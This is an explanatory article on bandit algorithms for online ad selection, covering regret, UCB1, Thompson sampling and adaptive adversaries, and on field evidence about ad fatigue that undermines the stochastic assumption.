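# Bandit algorithms when customers react to repeated advertising: why the stochastic assumption fails and how to choose

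## What does a bandit algorithm assume about the people who see the ads?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision maker repeatedly picks one of several options with uncertain payoffs, sees only what the picked option yields, and tries to collect as much as possible in total. A bandit algorithm is a rule for making these choices. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to decide which one to play each time. Thompson wrote the first paper on the subject in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where the options are treatments. Online advertising has since become a standard application, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) give it as their first example in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

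In the advertising version, a website has K ads and can show one per page view. The algorithm picks an ad and records whether the visitor clicks. It gets no data on whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different ad. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) makes the same point about a doctor, who learns how a patient did on the prescribed treatment but not how that patient would have done on another. Each page view can therefore earn a click, and page views are also the algorithm's only source of data. Always showing the ad with the best record so far (exploitation) risks settling on a mediocre ad because a better one had a few unlucky showings early on. Trying the other ads (exploration) reduces that risk but loses clicks when those ads are worse.

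The well-known algorithms handle this trade-off extremely well, as long as people respond to an ad the same way no matter how often the site has already shown it. This assumption is easy to miss in the mathematics, and it is not a safe one for advertising.

### Arms, rewards and regret

Each ad is an arm. The reward $x_{a,t}$ of ad $a$ at page view $t$ is 1 if the visitor would click on the ad and 0 if not. Papers on worst-case algorithms tend to use the equivalent loss, $\ell_{a,t} = 1 - x_{a,t}$. The horizon $T$ is the number of page views in the campaign. If each ad $a$ has a fixed click probability $\mu_a$, and $\mu^*$ is the highest of these, the gap of ad $a$ is $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$. For example, if there are two ads, A with a click probability of 5% and B with 4%, B's gap is 0.01, so showing B instead of A loses an average of 0.01 clicks per page view.

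Regret is the shortfall against the best single ad:

$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{a,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{a_t,t}$$

where $a_t$ is the ad the algorithm picked at page view $t$. The benchmark is one ad for the whole campaign, not the ideal ad for each visitor.

Since clicks are partly luck, $R_T$ is random, and there are two ways to average it. Expected regret, $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$, compares the algorithm with whichever ad turned out best in hindsight. Pseudo-regret puts the maximum outside the average,

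$$\bar{R}_T = \max_{a} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{a,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{a_t,t}\right]$$

and so compares it with the ad that is best in expectation. Pseudo-regret is the weaker measure and never exceeds expected regret. The difference shows up with two ads that both have a click probability of exactly 5%. Over 10,000 page views pseudo-regret is zero whatever the algorithm does, because neither ad is better. But one of the two will have had the luckier run, and if their clicks are independent the luckier one would have collected about 512 clicks on average against an expected 500. Expected regret is therefore about 12 clicks, all of it noise. Noise of this kind grows like $\sqrt{T}$, which is why Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi work with pseudo-regret when click probabilities are fixed: it can stay as low as order $\log T$, and expected regret in general cannot.

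With fixed click probabilities, pseudo-regret is $\bar{R}_T = \sum_a \Delta_a \, \mathbb{E}[n_a(T)]$, where $n_a(T)$ is the number of times the algorithm has shown ad $a$ by the end. For a given set of ads, it depends only on how often, on average, the algorithm shows each of the weaker ones.

### The stochastic assumption

That last formula assumes that each arm $a$ has a reward distribution $D_a$, unknown to the algorithm. Whenever the algorithm picks $a$, the environment draws a reward from $D_a$, independently of everything that has happened before. When the reward is a click, this means each ad's click probability does not change over time. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses ad selection as one of three motivating examples and states this condition explicitly.

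The stochastic assumption rules out calendar effects, such as a coat ad that does better in November, and streaks, where one visitor's click makes the next visitor's more likely. It also rules out any influence of past showings, so the thousandth showing of an ad must have the same click probability as the first. Repeated exposure threatens this last condition because an ad's click probability may depend on what the algorithm showed earlier, while the algorithm still treats it as constant.

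Slivkins illustrates this condition by giving each ad a tape of $T$ cells, filled in before the campaign starts with independent draws from $D_a$. Each time the algorithm shows the ad, it reads the next cell. Under the stochastic assumption, every cell on the tape has the same chance of holding a click, however many the algorithm has already read. If the audience tires of an ad, clicks become scarcer further along the tape, so the early cells don't predict the later ones well. If seeing ad A also changes how people respond to ad B, a separate tape can't represent B, because what its next cell holds depends on how many times the algorithm has shown A.

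The assumption seemed natural for advertising mostly because the models describe a population, not a person. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the unknown parameter of each banner ad is its click-through rate "among the population of users who frequent the site". In a similar example about news headlines, Slivkins treats each user as an independent draw from a fixed distribution over users. Both models in effect treat every page view as coming from someone with no history with the ad. But people who frequent a site come back, and the model has no way to record that a visitor has already seen the ad four times. This omission matters if repetition affects the response, and marketing researchers have studied ad fatigue for decades.

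In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) write that stochastic bandits suit alternatives that "do not react to the learner". They also write that pay-per-click advertising would be a textbook case of stochastic bandits if not for click fraud, in which bots imitate users to mislead the algorithm. These statements are consistent only if real users do not react to the ads they see. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi list other ways in which ad placement differs from the basic bandit problem: the pool of ads may change, and there may be a cap on how often each ad can run. Neither source includes real users getting bored among its exceptions.

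### How UCB1 and Thompson sampling choose

UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") gives each ad a score and shows the ad with the highest one. It shows every ad once to begin with, and after that the score at page view $t$ is

$$\hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the ad's average reward so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has shown it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an ad with few showings and shrinks as showings accumulate, so an ad can earn a high score either by doing well or by being little known.

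Suppose after 10,000 page views ad A has 300 clicks from 6,000 showings and ad B has 160 from 4,000. Their averages are 0.05 and 0.04, and their bonuses are about 0.055 and 0.068. B's total is slightly higher (0.108 against 0.105), so UCB1 shows B next even though its average is lower.

Thompson sampling represents its uncertainty about each ad's click probability with a probability distribution. In the version in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), every ad starts with the Beta(1,1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A click adds 1 to the first parameter, and a showing without a click adds 1 to the second. At each page view, the algorithm draws one random value from each ad's distribution and shows the ad with the highest value. An ad with few showings has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and wins, but an ad with many showings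 and a low click rate almost never does. With the same data as before, A has Beta(301, 5701) and B has Beta(161, 3841). Thompson sampling therefore shows B only about one time in a hundred, while UCB1 still shows it often.

Neither rule uses the order of the observations. Three hundred clicks from 6,000 showings count the same whether they were spread evenly over time or came mostly in the first week. This is correct for a coin of fixed bias, because the order of the flips carries no information about the bias.

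### Why fixed click rates keep regret down to log T

The proof for UCB1 is short enough to follow in outline, and it shows where the assumption does its work. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that the algorithm can show a weaker ad at page view $t$ only if at least one of three things is true:

- the best ad's average has fallen so far below its true click probability that even the bonus does not make up the difference;
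- the weaker ad's average is above its true click probability by more than its bonus;
- the algorithm has shown the weaker ad fewer than $8 \ln T / \Delta_a^2$ times, so that its bonus is still large enough to cover the gap.

Averages of independent draws from a fixed distribution concentrate around the mean, and the bonus is wide enough that each of the first two events has probability at most $1/t^3$. Over the whole campaign, these two events account for only a few showings. The remaining showings of a weaker ad are capped at $8 \ln T / \Delta_a^2$, and each adds $\Delta_a$ to the pseudo-regret, so each weaker ad contributes at most about $8 \ln T / \Delta_a$.

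For ads A and B and a campaign of ten million page views, the cap is about 1.3 million showings of B, or about 12,900 lost clicks out of a possible 500,000. Doubling the campaign to twenty million raises the cap by only about 55,000 showings. This slow growth makes logarithmic regret attractive, because the algorithm loses clicks while it learns which ad is best but very few afterwards. That holds only if what it learned stays true. If the click probabilities change, an ad's observed average can be far from its current click probability even without bad luck, and the argument about the first two events fails.

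No algorithm can do fundamentally better than order $\log T$. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985. Their theorem covers any algorithm that does reasonably well everywhere, in the sense that on every set of fixed click probabilities it shows each weaker ad a number of times that grows more slowly than any power of $T$. (Without some such condition the claim would be false, since an algorithm that always shows ad A has no regret whenever A happens to be best.) For every such algorithm,

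$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\bar{R}_T}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{a:\, \Delta_a > 0} \frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a, \mu^*)}$$

where the denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell a coin of bias $\mu_a$ from a coin of bias $\mu^*$. For clicks it equals $\mu_a \ln(\mu_a/\mu^*)$ plus the matching term for non-clicks, $(1-\mu_a) \ln[(1-\mu_a)/(1-\mu^*)]$. In words, regret must eventually grow at least in proportion to $\ln T$, and the constant is larger when a weaker ad is hard to tell from the best one.

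This is because a good algorithm has to allow for the possibility that its estimates are wrong. If B's click probability were slightly over 5% instead of 4%, the algorithm would have to show B nearly all the time. The only way to distinguish the two cases is to show B, and doing so reliably enough takes about $\ln T / \mathrm{kl}(\mu_B, \mu^*)$ showings.

The Lai–Robbins formula is asymptotic, but if we apply it at ten million page views, the floor for these two ads is about 14,300 showings of B and 143 lost clicks. The bound for UCB1 is roughly ninety times higher. Much of the difference comes from low click rates, because UCB1's bonus has to be safe for any reward between 0 and 1, including rewards much noisier than a click that comes one time in twenty. Slivkins notes that the UCB1 bound is within a constant factor of the floor when $\mu^*$ is well away from 0 and 1, for instance between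 1/4 and 3/4, but few banner ads have click rates close to that range. For 0-or-1 rewards, Thompson sampling has a proven bound whose leading term comes arbitrarily close to the floor.

By the end of those ten million page views, an efficient algorithm has given B about 0.14% of the traffic and A all the rest. This is ideal if people don't react to the repetition, but if they do, the algorithm keeps showing them the same ad while gathering almost no new evidence about the other one.

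### Fixed, drifting and reacting audiences

Click rates can change because of outside events or because of the ads a site has already shown. Foster and Rakhlin distinguish between data from a fixed process, data from a process that changes over time, and data from a process that changes in response to the learner's actions. An umbrella ad does better in a wet week, whatever the site showed the week before. An ad that people have grown tired of does worse because the site kept showing it. If a campaign ran only one ad, its click log can look exactly the same in both cases, with a click rate that slides from 5% to 3%. Pausing the ad may revive it if the audience is tired of it, but won't help if the weather caused the drop.

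Theorists describe both cases in terms of an adversary, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi define simply as the mechanism that sets the rewards. An oblivious adversary sets them without regard to the algorithm's past choices. The rewards may vary erratically, but the whole table of them could exist before the first page view. Season and weather fit this description, and so do fixed click probabilities, the special case where the table consists of independent draws. An adaptive adversary ("non-oblivious" in their survey) may let the rewards at page view $t$ depend on the algorithm's earlier choices $a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}$, as happens when an audience tires of an ad.

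The definition of an adversary does not require malice. Lykouris and colleagues use an adaptive adversary to model click fraud, which does involve an enemy. But Slivkins illustrates the same concept with users who gradually get used to a website's new layout, and with a discount that leads people to try a product, like it and recommend it, so that more of them will later pay full price. In the discount case, the "adversary" helps the seller. Theorists keep the term because a guarantee against an opponent who may do anything also covers every milder environment.

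Regret is ambiguous when the audience reacts to the ads it has seen. Suppose a site shows only ad A until its click rate sinks to 3%, while ad B, which nobody has seen, would have drawn 4% at any given page view. Under ordinary regret, "always show B" counts as earning 4% for the whole campaign. But if the site had shown only B, people would have tired of B too, and its click rate would have fallen. The guarantees for EXP3, the standard algorithm for arbitrary rewards, are stated in terms of ordinary regret. Policy regret instead uses what the other campaign would have earned once the audience had reacted to it.

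## How do people respond when they see the same ad again?

Advertising researchers use "wear-in" for the rise in response over the first few exposures, as people notice an ad, understand it and begin to remember it. "Wear-out" is the later fall, as they get bored or annoyed. An ad can go through both, but the turning point differs a great deal from study to study, and some studies find none.

What people are tired of also matters. If they are tired of one creative (a particular picture and text), a new one from the same advertiser wins back their attention. If they are tired of the advertiser, a new picture does little good, but another company's ad still works. If they have learned to ignore all the ads on a site, the site has to show fewer ads or better ones. For a bandit algorithm, boredom with one creative lowers one arm's click rate, while boredom with ads in general lowers every arm's,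 including those of ads nobody has seen yet. The largest experiments measure reactions to ads in general. The evidence on repeating a single ad is thinner and more mixed.

### Liking, remembering and being annoyed

*Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) is a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter decides how many times each participant sees the ad. Attitude was most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth. On these measures, wear-in lasts quite a long time.

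The laboratory figure of ten exposures is not a sound guide for a website, because laboratory participants are made to look at the ad, whereas a visitor to a news site can scroll past it. The laboratory work also measured attitude and recall rather than clicks. Sahni (2011) notes in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures* that many early laboratory studies measured recall, which later turned out to predict sales poorly. Recall and clicks could move in opposite directions, since someone who remembers an ad well already knows what is behind it and has less reason to click.

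The answer can also depend on when people are asked. *Ad wearout wearout* (Kronrod and Huber, 2019) reports a field study in which people were more annoyed during the campaign with a brand that advertised more often, but preferred that brand several weeks later. An online experiment that questioned people at four points in time reproduced the reversal and supports the explanation that annoyance fades faster than memory of the brand. A researcher who asked only during the campaign would have concluded that the repetition did harm.

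A bandit algorithm that learns from clicks gets its data within seconds of showing an ad, and that data leaves out sales that come later or without a click. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley describe a large experiment with a North American retailer in which an estimated 78% of the effect on sales came from people who saw the ads and never clicked. A falling click rate is therefore good evidence that people click less, but much weaker evidence that the ad has stopped working. This distinction doesn't matter to the algorithm, because its task is to estimate the click rate.

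### Why click rates by frequency mislead

If we look for wear-out in a click log in the obvious way, by comparing the click rates for people's first showing of an ad, their second and so on, we are comparing different groups of people. Only frequent visitors see the ad ten times, so the rate for tenth showings covers only them, while the rate for first showings covers everyone who saw the ad.

Suppose 1,000 people see an ad each time they visit a site. Of these, 900 visit once and click with probability 6%, while the other 100 visit ten times and click with probability 2% on every visit. The click rate is 5.6% on first showings and 2% on all later ones. The log appears to show wear-out after a single exposure, even though nobody became less likely to click.

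The opposite error can also occur, with fatigue mistaken for wear-in. If the one-time visitors click at 2%, and the frequent visitors start at 6% and tire until they click at 4%, the click rate in the log rises from 2.4% on first showings to 4% on tenth showings. This pattern is plausible because advertisers aim their ads at people who already seem interested.

Lewis's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Measuring the effects of online advertising on human behavior*, used a natural experiment on the Yahoo! front page, where the number of times people saw an ad varied for reasons unrelated to their interest in it. For some campaigns, a simple regression of response on frequency suggested that each additional showing did more than the last, but that pattern disappeared once Lewis used only the unrelated variation. The simple regression also suggested diminishing returns for many other campaigns that in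 fact had little or no wear-out.

Following the same people over time would fix both of the invented examples, but it wouldn't account for how people's behavior changes from day to day. On days when people spend hours online, they see more ads and do more of everything else, which Lewis and colleagues call activity bias. In one of their cases, a national brand ran display ads on Yahoo! for a single day, and searches related to the brand roughly doubled among the people who saw them. Searches rose almost as much in a control group that saw an irrelevant ad instead, so the true effect of the brand's ads was 5.1%.

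The retailer experiment shows how large the bias can be. It covered about 1.6 million existing customers, 81% of them in a treatment group eligible to see the ads. The researchers also ignored the control group and compared treated customers who had seen the ads with those who had not, as an analyst without an experiment would have to do. The estimated effect was three times as large as the experimental one and had the opposite sign. People who used Yahoo! heavily bought less from this retailer whether or not they saw its ads.

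Randomization solves the problem because chance, rather than browsing habits, decides who sees the ad. To measure wear-out, the experiment must also randomize how many times people see the ad, or when.

### Repeating one advertiser's ad

Sahni's 11 field experiments randomized both how many times people saw an ad and how much time passed between exposures. Each experiment advertised a different restaurant on a restaurant search website in India. Nearly all of these restaurants had never advertised there before, so few visitors could have already seen their ads on the site. At each visit, the site randomly assigned the person to an ad condition, where each page had some random chance of showing the restaurant's banner, or a no-ad condition, where the banner slot held an unrelated dummy. Two people who opened the same number of pages could therefore see the ad a different number of times. Because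 the site repeated the assignment at each visit, two people who came back equally often could also have different gaps between the visits on which they saw the ad.

Within a visit, the ad condition raised the chance that someone opened the restaurant's page by 15% and the chance that they looked up its phone number by 48%. Seeing the ad several times in one visit had more effect than seeing it once, which is consistent with wear-in. But on return visits, showing the ad again added less if people had already seen ads for that restaurant on earlier visits. This is a pattern of diminishing returns, which is milder than people being put off by the ad.

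The more surprising result is about spacing. The traditional model treats advertising as a stock of goodwill that leaks away, so that ads shown on days $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ are worth

$$G = \sum_i \delta^{\,t - t_i}$$

on day $t$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. In this model the later an ad comes before the purchase, the better, and it makes no difference how close the ads are to one another. Take $\delta = 0.9$ and someone who orders dinner on day 14. Ads on days 12 and 13 give a stock of 1.71, and ads on days 3 and 13 only 1.21. Sahni found that people tend to respond the other way round. When the visits with ads were less than two weeks apart, widening the gap increased the average effect, even though it moved some ads further from the purchase. A statistical test rejected the goodwill model in favour of one based on how people memorize things, where practice works better when it is spread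 out.

The number of past showings is therefore not enough to predict how a person will respond. Two people who have each seen an ad four times may respond differently if one saw it four times today and the other once a week for a month. Theorists have begun to include timing in scheduling models. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a benefit that depends on the number of showings and a penalty that depends on how recent they are.

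There is probably no typical wear-out curve either. In the Yahoo! data, returns to some campaigns fell significantly after one or two showings, while returns to others were still constant after fifty. Lewis measured clicks and new-account sign-ups, which are the kinds of outcomes a bandit algorithm uses. The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an industry body, reviewed the evidence and reached a compatible conclusion. It found that true wear-out of a creative is less common than people once assumed, and that it tends to occur when an ad is poor or when people see it very often in a short time. An algorithm that has settled on one ad can easily cause such frequent exposure.

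If people are tired of the creative and not of the advertiser, variety should help. Braun and Moe, in *Online Display Advertising*, modelled how people respond to each ad given which creatives they had already seen and when, with terms for wear-out and for recovery after a rest. In a simulated campaign that chose creatives according to each person's history, expected visits to the advertiser's website rose by 12.7% and expected conversions by 13.8%. These gains depend on how well the model separates fatigue from differences between people. The model does allow for those differences and for the correlation between seeing ads and visiting the site. Moriwaki and colleagues (2019), in *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection*, tested the idea online and found that an ad-selection system got more clicks and conversions when it accounted for fatigue.

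Some null results in this literature deserve less weight than others because purchases are so noisy. Lewis and colleagues work through a typical case in which customers spend an average of $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, and a successful campaign raises spending by 5%, or 35 cents. The expected t-statistic is 3.30 with a million people in each group but 1.04 with 100,000, so the smaller experiment would usually miss a profitable campaign. Wear-out is a change in an effect of this size, so it is even harder to detect.

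Changes in click rate are much easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4.5% as reliably as in the million-person case takes only about 40,000 people per group, each shown the ad once. A well-designed experiment that finds no decline in clicks is therefore informative, and there is no good reason to assume that every ad wears out.

### How Google measured reactions to ads in general

Google's search-ads group wanted to know whether changes to the search page that expose people to more ads, or worse ones, make them less willing to click on ads at all. It calls a lasting fall in willingness to click ads blindness, and a lasting rise ads sightedness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how they measured these changes.

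A simple A/B test makes it hard to isolate how learning changes people's clicking. Some browsers, which Google tells apart by their cookies, keep the current page (A), and others get the new one (B) for several months. The click rate under B will differ from the first day simply because the page is different. With more ads on the page, for instance, each may get a smaller share of the clicks. The effect of learning comes on top of this immediate effect and is often much smaller. The immediate effect also changes with the season and with other updates to the ad system. The group tried to correct for these changes with statistical models and found it "basically impossible".

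Its first solution was a post-period, in which both groups go back to seeing A after the B treatment ends. This is an A/A test, which engineers normally use to check their equipment for bias, since two groups that see the same page should behave the same way. An A/A test before the experiment confirms that the groups started out alike. If the former B group then clicks less than the other group during the post-period, the months of B must be the cause. The drawback is that this effect can't be measured until the treatment ends.

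The second solution gives results while the experiment is still running. Google added another group of cookies that also see B, but picked a new group each day from a large pool that otherwise sees A. People in this cookie-day group therefore see the new page with habits they formed on the old one. The table uses invented click rates to show which effect the comparison isolates.

| Group | Page in past weeks | Page today | Click rate per ad |
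|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 5.0% |
| Cookie-day | A | B | 4.6% |
| Fixed cookies | B | B | 4.3% |

An ordinary A/B test would compare 5.0% with 4.3% and show a 14% drop. The cookie-day group splits that drop into the immediate effect of the page, from 5.0% to 4.6%, and the learned reaction, from 4.6% to 4.3%. Seasonal changes and system updates affect the 4.6% and 4.3% groups equally, because both see B on the same day.

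Hohnhold and colleagues plotted this comparison for ten changes to ad load and ranking. In each case the willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and exponential curves with one common learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Such a curve has the form

$$p(t) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\, e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $p_0$ is the click probability at the start, $p_\infty$ the level it is heading for, and $\tau$ sets how long the change takes. To see what this means for a short test, suppose the click probability is on its way from 5% to 4% and $\tau$ is 60 days. After two weeks it has reached only 4.79%, about a fifth of the eventual drop. After 90 days it is at 4.22%, still not all the way. These curves describe the population as a whole. They don't establish that any one person changes exponentially, and a mixture of people who adapt quickly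 and people who adapt slowly could look much the same.

The reaction can be positive. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, trace both blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads people previously saw or clicked, judged by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. People who have had good experiences with a site's ads click more readily on the next one. An ad can therefore raise or lower the click rates of all the others, depending on its quality.

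One objection is that cookies do not reliably represent people, since many users delete them and those who keep the same cookie for three months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that this kind of flaw would not explain why the measured effects correlate with ad quality. They also ran other checks, including negative controls. Together these are fairly convincing evidence that the effect is not an artefact, but weaker evidence about whether it is the same size among people who clear their cookies.

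In response to these results, Google changed its search ad auction in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term impact on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years, and reported that this benefited both users and the business. Anyone relying only on short A/B tests would have expected the cut to lose a lot of money.

### How long the reaction takes

LinkedIn repeated Google's design on its news feed, using logged-in members instead of cookies. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) varied the minimum gap between two ads from three to nine, where the usual gap was six, and kept ad quality the same. About a million members stayed at each setting for roughly three months. Some 50 million others had a 0.42% chance of seeing a changed feed and otherwise saw the normal one, which made them the equivalent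 of Google's cookie-day group.

Members who got dense ads became less willing to click on them, and members who got sparse ads became more willing, as at Google. But this learned change was much smaller than the immediate effect of ad density. The total number of interactions with ordinary posts did not measurably change in the long term, although the number of members who interacted with the feed did.

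How quickly people's reactions changed depended on how often they visited. Daily users reacted strongly at the start and then settled. Members who had not visited for a month began with a much weaker reaction and gradually caught up. This would make sense if people learn from the number of ads they see rather than the number of days that pass, since a rare visitor needs months to see what a daily user sees in a week. For the same reason, three months was too short for reactions to settle across the whole population, and Yan and colleagues report that most of the long-term effects had not levelled off by then.

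The internet radio service Pandora ran a much longer test. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups had three, four or six ad breaks per hour, with slots for between one and two ads in each break. Advertisers did not fill every slot, so the group with the most ads heard about 5.0 per hour and the group with the fewest about 2.7. Pandora's contracts generally limited how often a listener could hear the same ad, so the study is mainly about the amount of advertising and only secondarily about repetition.

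By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by about 2.1%. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before it roughly stabilized. At first, 10% more ads reduced listening by about 0.2%, but by the end the reduction was about 0.7%, so an experiment of a month or two would have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three. In a second Pandora experiment, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) changed the ad load for more than seven million users over 18 months, and the effect on listening also took more than a year to stabilize.

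The Pandora and LinkedIn results seem to conflict on how large the slow part of the reaction is. Some of the difference is probably real, because an audio ad stops the music and a sponsored post is easy to skip. Some of it comes from what the researchers measured. At LinkedIn, most of the immediate drop in clicks per ad came with the denser layout and required no learning, whereas Pandora's listeners had to notice that there were more ads and then change a habit. LinkedIn's three months of data also cover only the beginning of a process that took Pandora's listeners a year.

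Click rates can miss the kind of reaction seen at Pandora. Only about 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service. Another 42% came from people listening on fewer days, and 40% from people who did not listen at all in the final month. On a website, the equivalent of that 40% would be visitors who no longer come, and a click rate per page view leaves them out. If the most irritated people leave first, the click rate among those who remain could hold steady or even rise while the site loses its audience.

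Heavier advertising does not always drive people away. Goli and colleagues cite a search-engine experiment by Sahni and Zhang in which more prominent ads increased usage, perhaps because search ads carry useful information. They also cite an earlier study by Sahni in which showing slightly fewer ads on the restaurant website did not change how much people used it.

The newest large experiment also comes from search, and its results are less encouraging. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports on more than five million users of an Android app store in Asia, who saw between one and six ads above their search results for 66 days from September 2023. Showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43% and reduced app installs by 5%. Most of that reduction may have nothing to do with fatigue, because the extra ads pushed better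 results down the page from the first day.

Usage is better evidence of a reaction that builds up. On an average day, 4.95% of users searched with one ad and 4.84% with six. Among people who saw four or more ads, this share fell by a modest but statistically significant amount during the experiment. But searches per user rose by about 3%, probably because people had to search again to find what they wanted. An algorithm that counted searches as success would have wrongly treated this increase as an improvement.

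The app store kept each user's number of ads constant throughout, and when it later deployed an adaptive system, it left 10% of users in fixed groups. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan explain that standard methods such as Thompson sampling, which choose afresh at every search, cannot provide a comparison between fixed groups, because each user has received a mixture of treatments. A bandit algorithm that chooses among ads has the same problem. Its choices determine which ads each person has seen, so perhaps nobody in its log has spent a month seeing only ad A or only ad B.

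## When does that reaction break the stochastic assumption?

People can tire of an ad without breaking the stochastic assumption, which is about the click rate an ad gets from whoever arrives next. If visitors never come back, that rate may stay constant even though they would tire of the ad if they saw it repeatedly.

### One tired person and a tired audience

Suppose a person clicks on ad A with probability 5% the first time they see it, and this probability is multiplied by 0.8 with each later showing, giving 4%, 3.2%, 2.56% and so on. On a site that people visit only once, everyone who sees A is seeing it for the first time. A's click rate is therefore still 5% a year later, and a bandit algorithm can treat each showing as a flip of the same biased coin.

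Now give the same ad a fixed audience of 10,000 people. After $k$ exposures each, its average click rate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} 0.05 \times 0.8^{\,j-1} = \frac{0.05\,(1-0.8^k)}{0.2\,k}$$

The average click rate is 3.36% over five exposures each and 2.23% over ten. The average understates the fall because it includes the early clicks, and the rate on the tenth exposure alone is only 0.67%. The first 50,000 showings bring about 1,681 clicks and the next 50,000 about 551. However long the campaign runs, these people will click no more than 2,500 times in total on average.

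### Writing the history into the loss

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) write the loss at page view $t$ as $f_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$, where $x_s$ is the arm the algorithm chose at page view $s$. This function includes the reaction to earlier choices, so the environment can fix every $f_t$ before the campaign starts and still respond to what the algorithm does.

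In the example, if the algorithm shows A at page view $t$, the expected loss is $1 - 0.05 \times 0.8^{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the current visitor has already seen A. With a fixed audience, the expected loss therefore depends on the algorithm's earlier choices, but if every visitor is new, $n$ is always zero and those choices have no effect.

An environment is oblivious if

$$f_t(x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, x_t) = f_t(x'_1, \ldots, x'_{t-1}, x_t)$$

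for any two histories that end in the same choice. Change that satisfies this equation is exogenous, in the terms that Liu and Jia (2026) use in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, and change that the algorithm's own choices cause is endogenous. The equation still allows seasonal change, which the stochastic assumption rules out.

*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) uses a more compact notation, writing an arm's mean reward as $\mu_i(t, n)$, where $t$ is time and $n$ is the number of times the algorithm has already chosen the arm. An arm is "restless" if only $t$ matters and "rested" if only $n$ does. If a site has shown a single ad from the start, $n$ is always $t-1$, so its click log cannot be used to separate fatigue from seasonal effects.

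Arora and colleagues also define environments with limited memory, where only the last $m$ choices affect the present loss. Here $m$ counts page views across all visitors, so it can be large even if each person remembers only one ad. If 10,000 people take turns visiting, each person's previous visit was 10,000 page views ago, so $m$ must be 10,000.

### What the reaction depends on

A general function of the whole history is too flexible to learn, so most models use one feature of the history. For example, suppose a visitor saw ad A on days 1, 2 and 3 and ad B on days 8 and 9. The table shows the number each kind of model would use if this visitor returned on day 10 or not until day 30.

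| The click probability depends on | Ad A, day 10 | Ad A, day 30 | Ad B, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total showings of this ad | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Showings of this ad in the past 7 days | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Days since the last showing of this ad | 7 | 27 | 1 |
| Total showings of all ads | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If fatigue depends only on the total number of times the ad has been shown, it is permanent, and pausing the ad does not reduce it. The numerical example above and the rested rotting bandits of Seznec and colleagues are both cases of this.

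Counting only the showings within a window of recent rounds allows for people forgetting older ones. *Weighted Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Igoe and colleagues, 2023) studies this class, where an arm's loss depends on how often the algorithm chose it in the last $m$ rounds, including the present one. For $m = 1$ this is the ordinary stochastic bandit. A plain count ignores order, so A, B, A and B, A, A both give a count of 2 for the final showing of A. If showings in the present round have weight 1, those in the previous round 1/2 and those in the round before that 1/4, the totals are 1.25 and 1.5, and the second visitor can be more tired of A than the first. Weighting is more realistic, but it greatly increases the number of possible values. Over ten rounds a plain count takes only ten values, while a weighted one can take up to 512.

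Models of recovery use the time since the last showing. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency* (2022) lists them as a third stream of research beside rested and restless bandits. A more general version, in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Bandits with Nonstationary Rewards* (2025), gives each arm a state that moves one way when the algorithm picks the arm and another way when it doesn't. Some models combine recovery with a count. Darmasubramanian and colleagues set the value of the $i$-th ad, shown at time $t_i$, to

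$$B(i) - \gamma \sum_{j<i} \delta^{\,t_i - t_j}$$

where $B(i)$ depends only on how many ads came before, $\gamma$ is the strength of the annoyance and $\delta$ sets how slowly it fades. With $\delta = 0.9$ per day, yesterday's ad adds 0.9 to the sum and an ad from a month ago about 0.04. Fading of this sort has no sharp cutoff, but a long enough window approximates it well, as Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026) show for a related model in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*. At 0.9 per day, an exposure has less than 1% of its original weight after 44 days.

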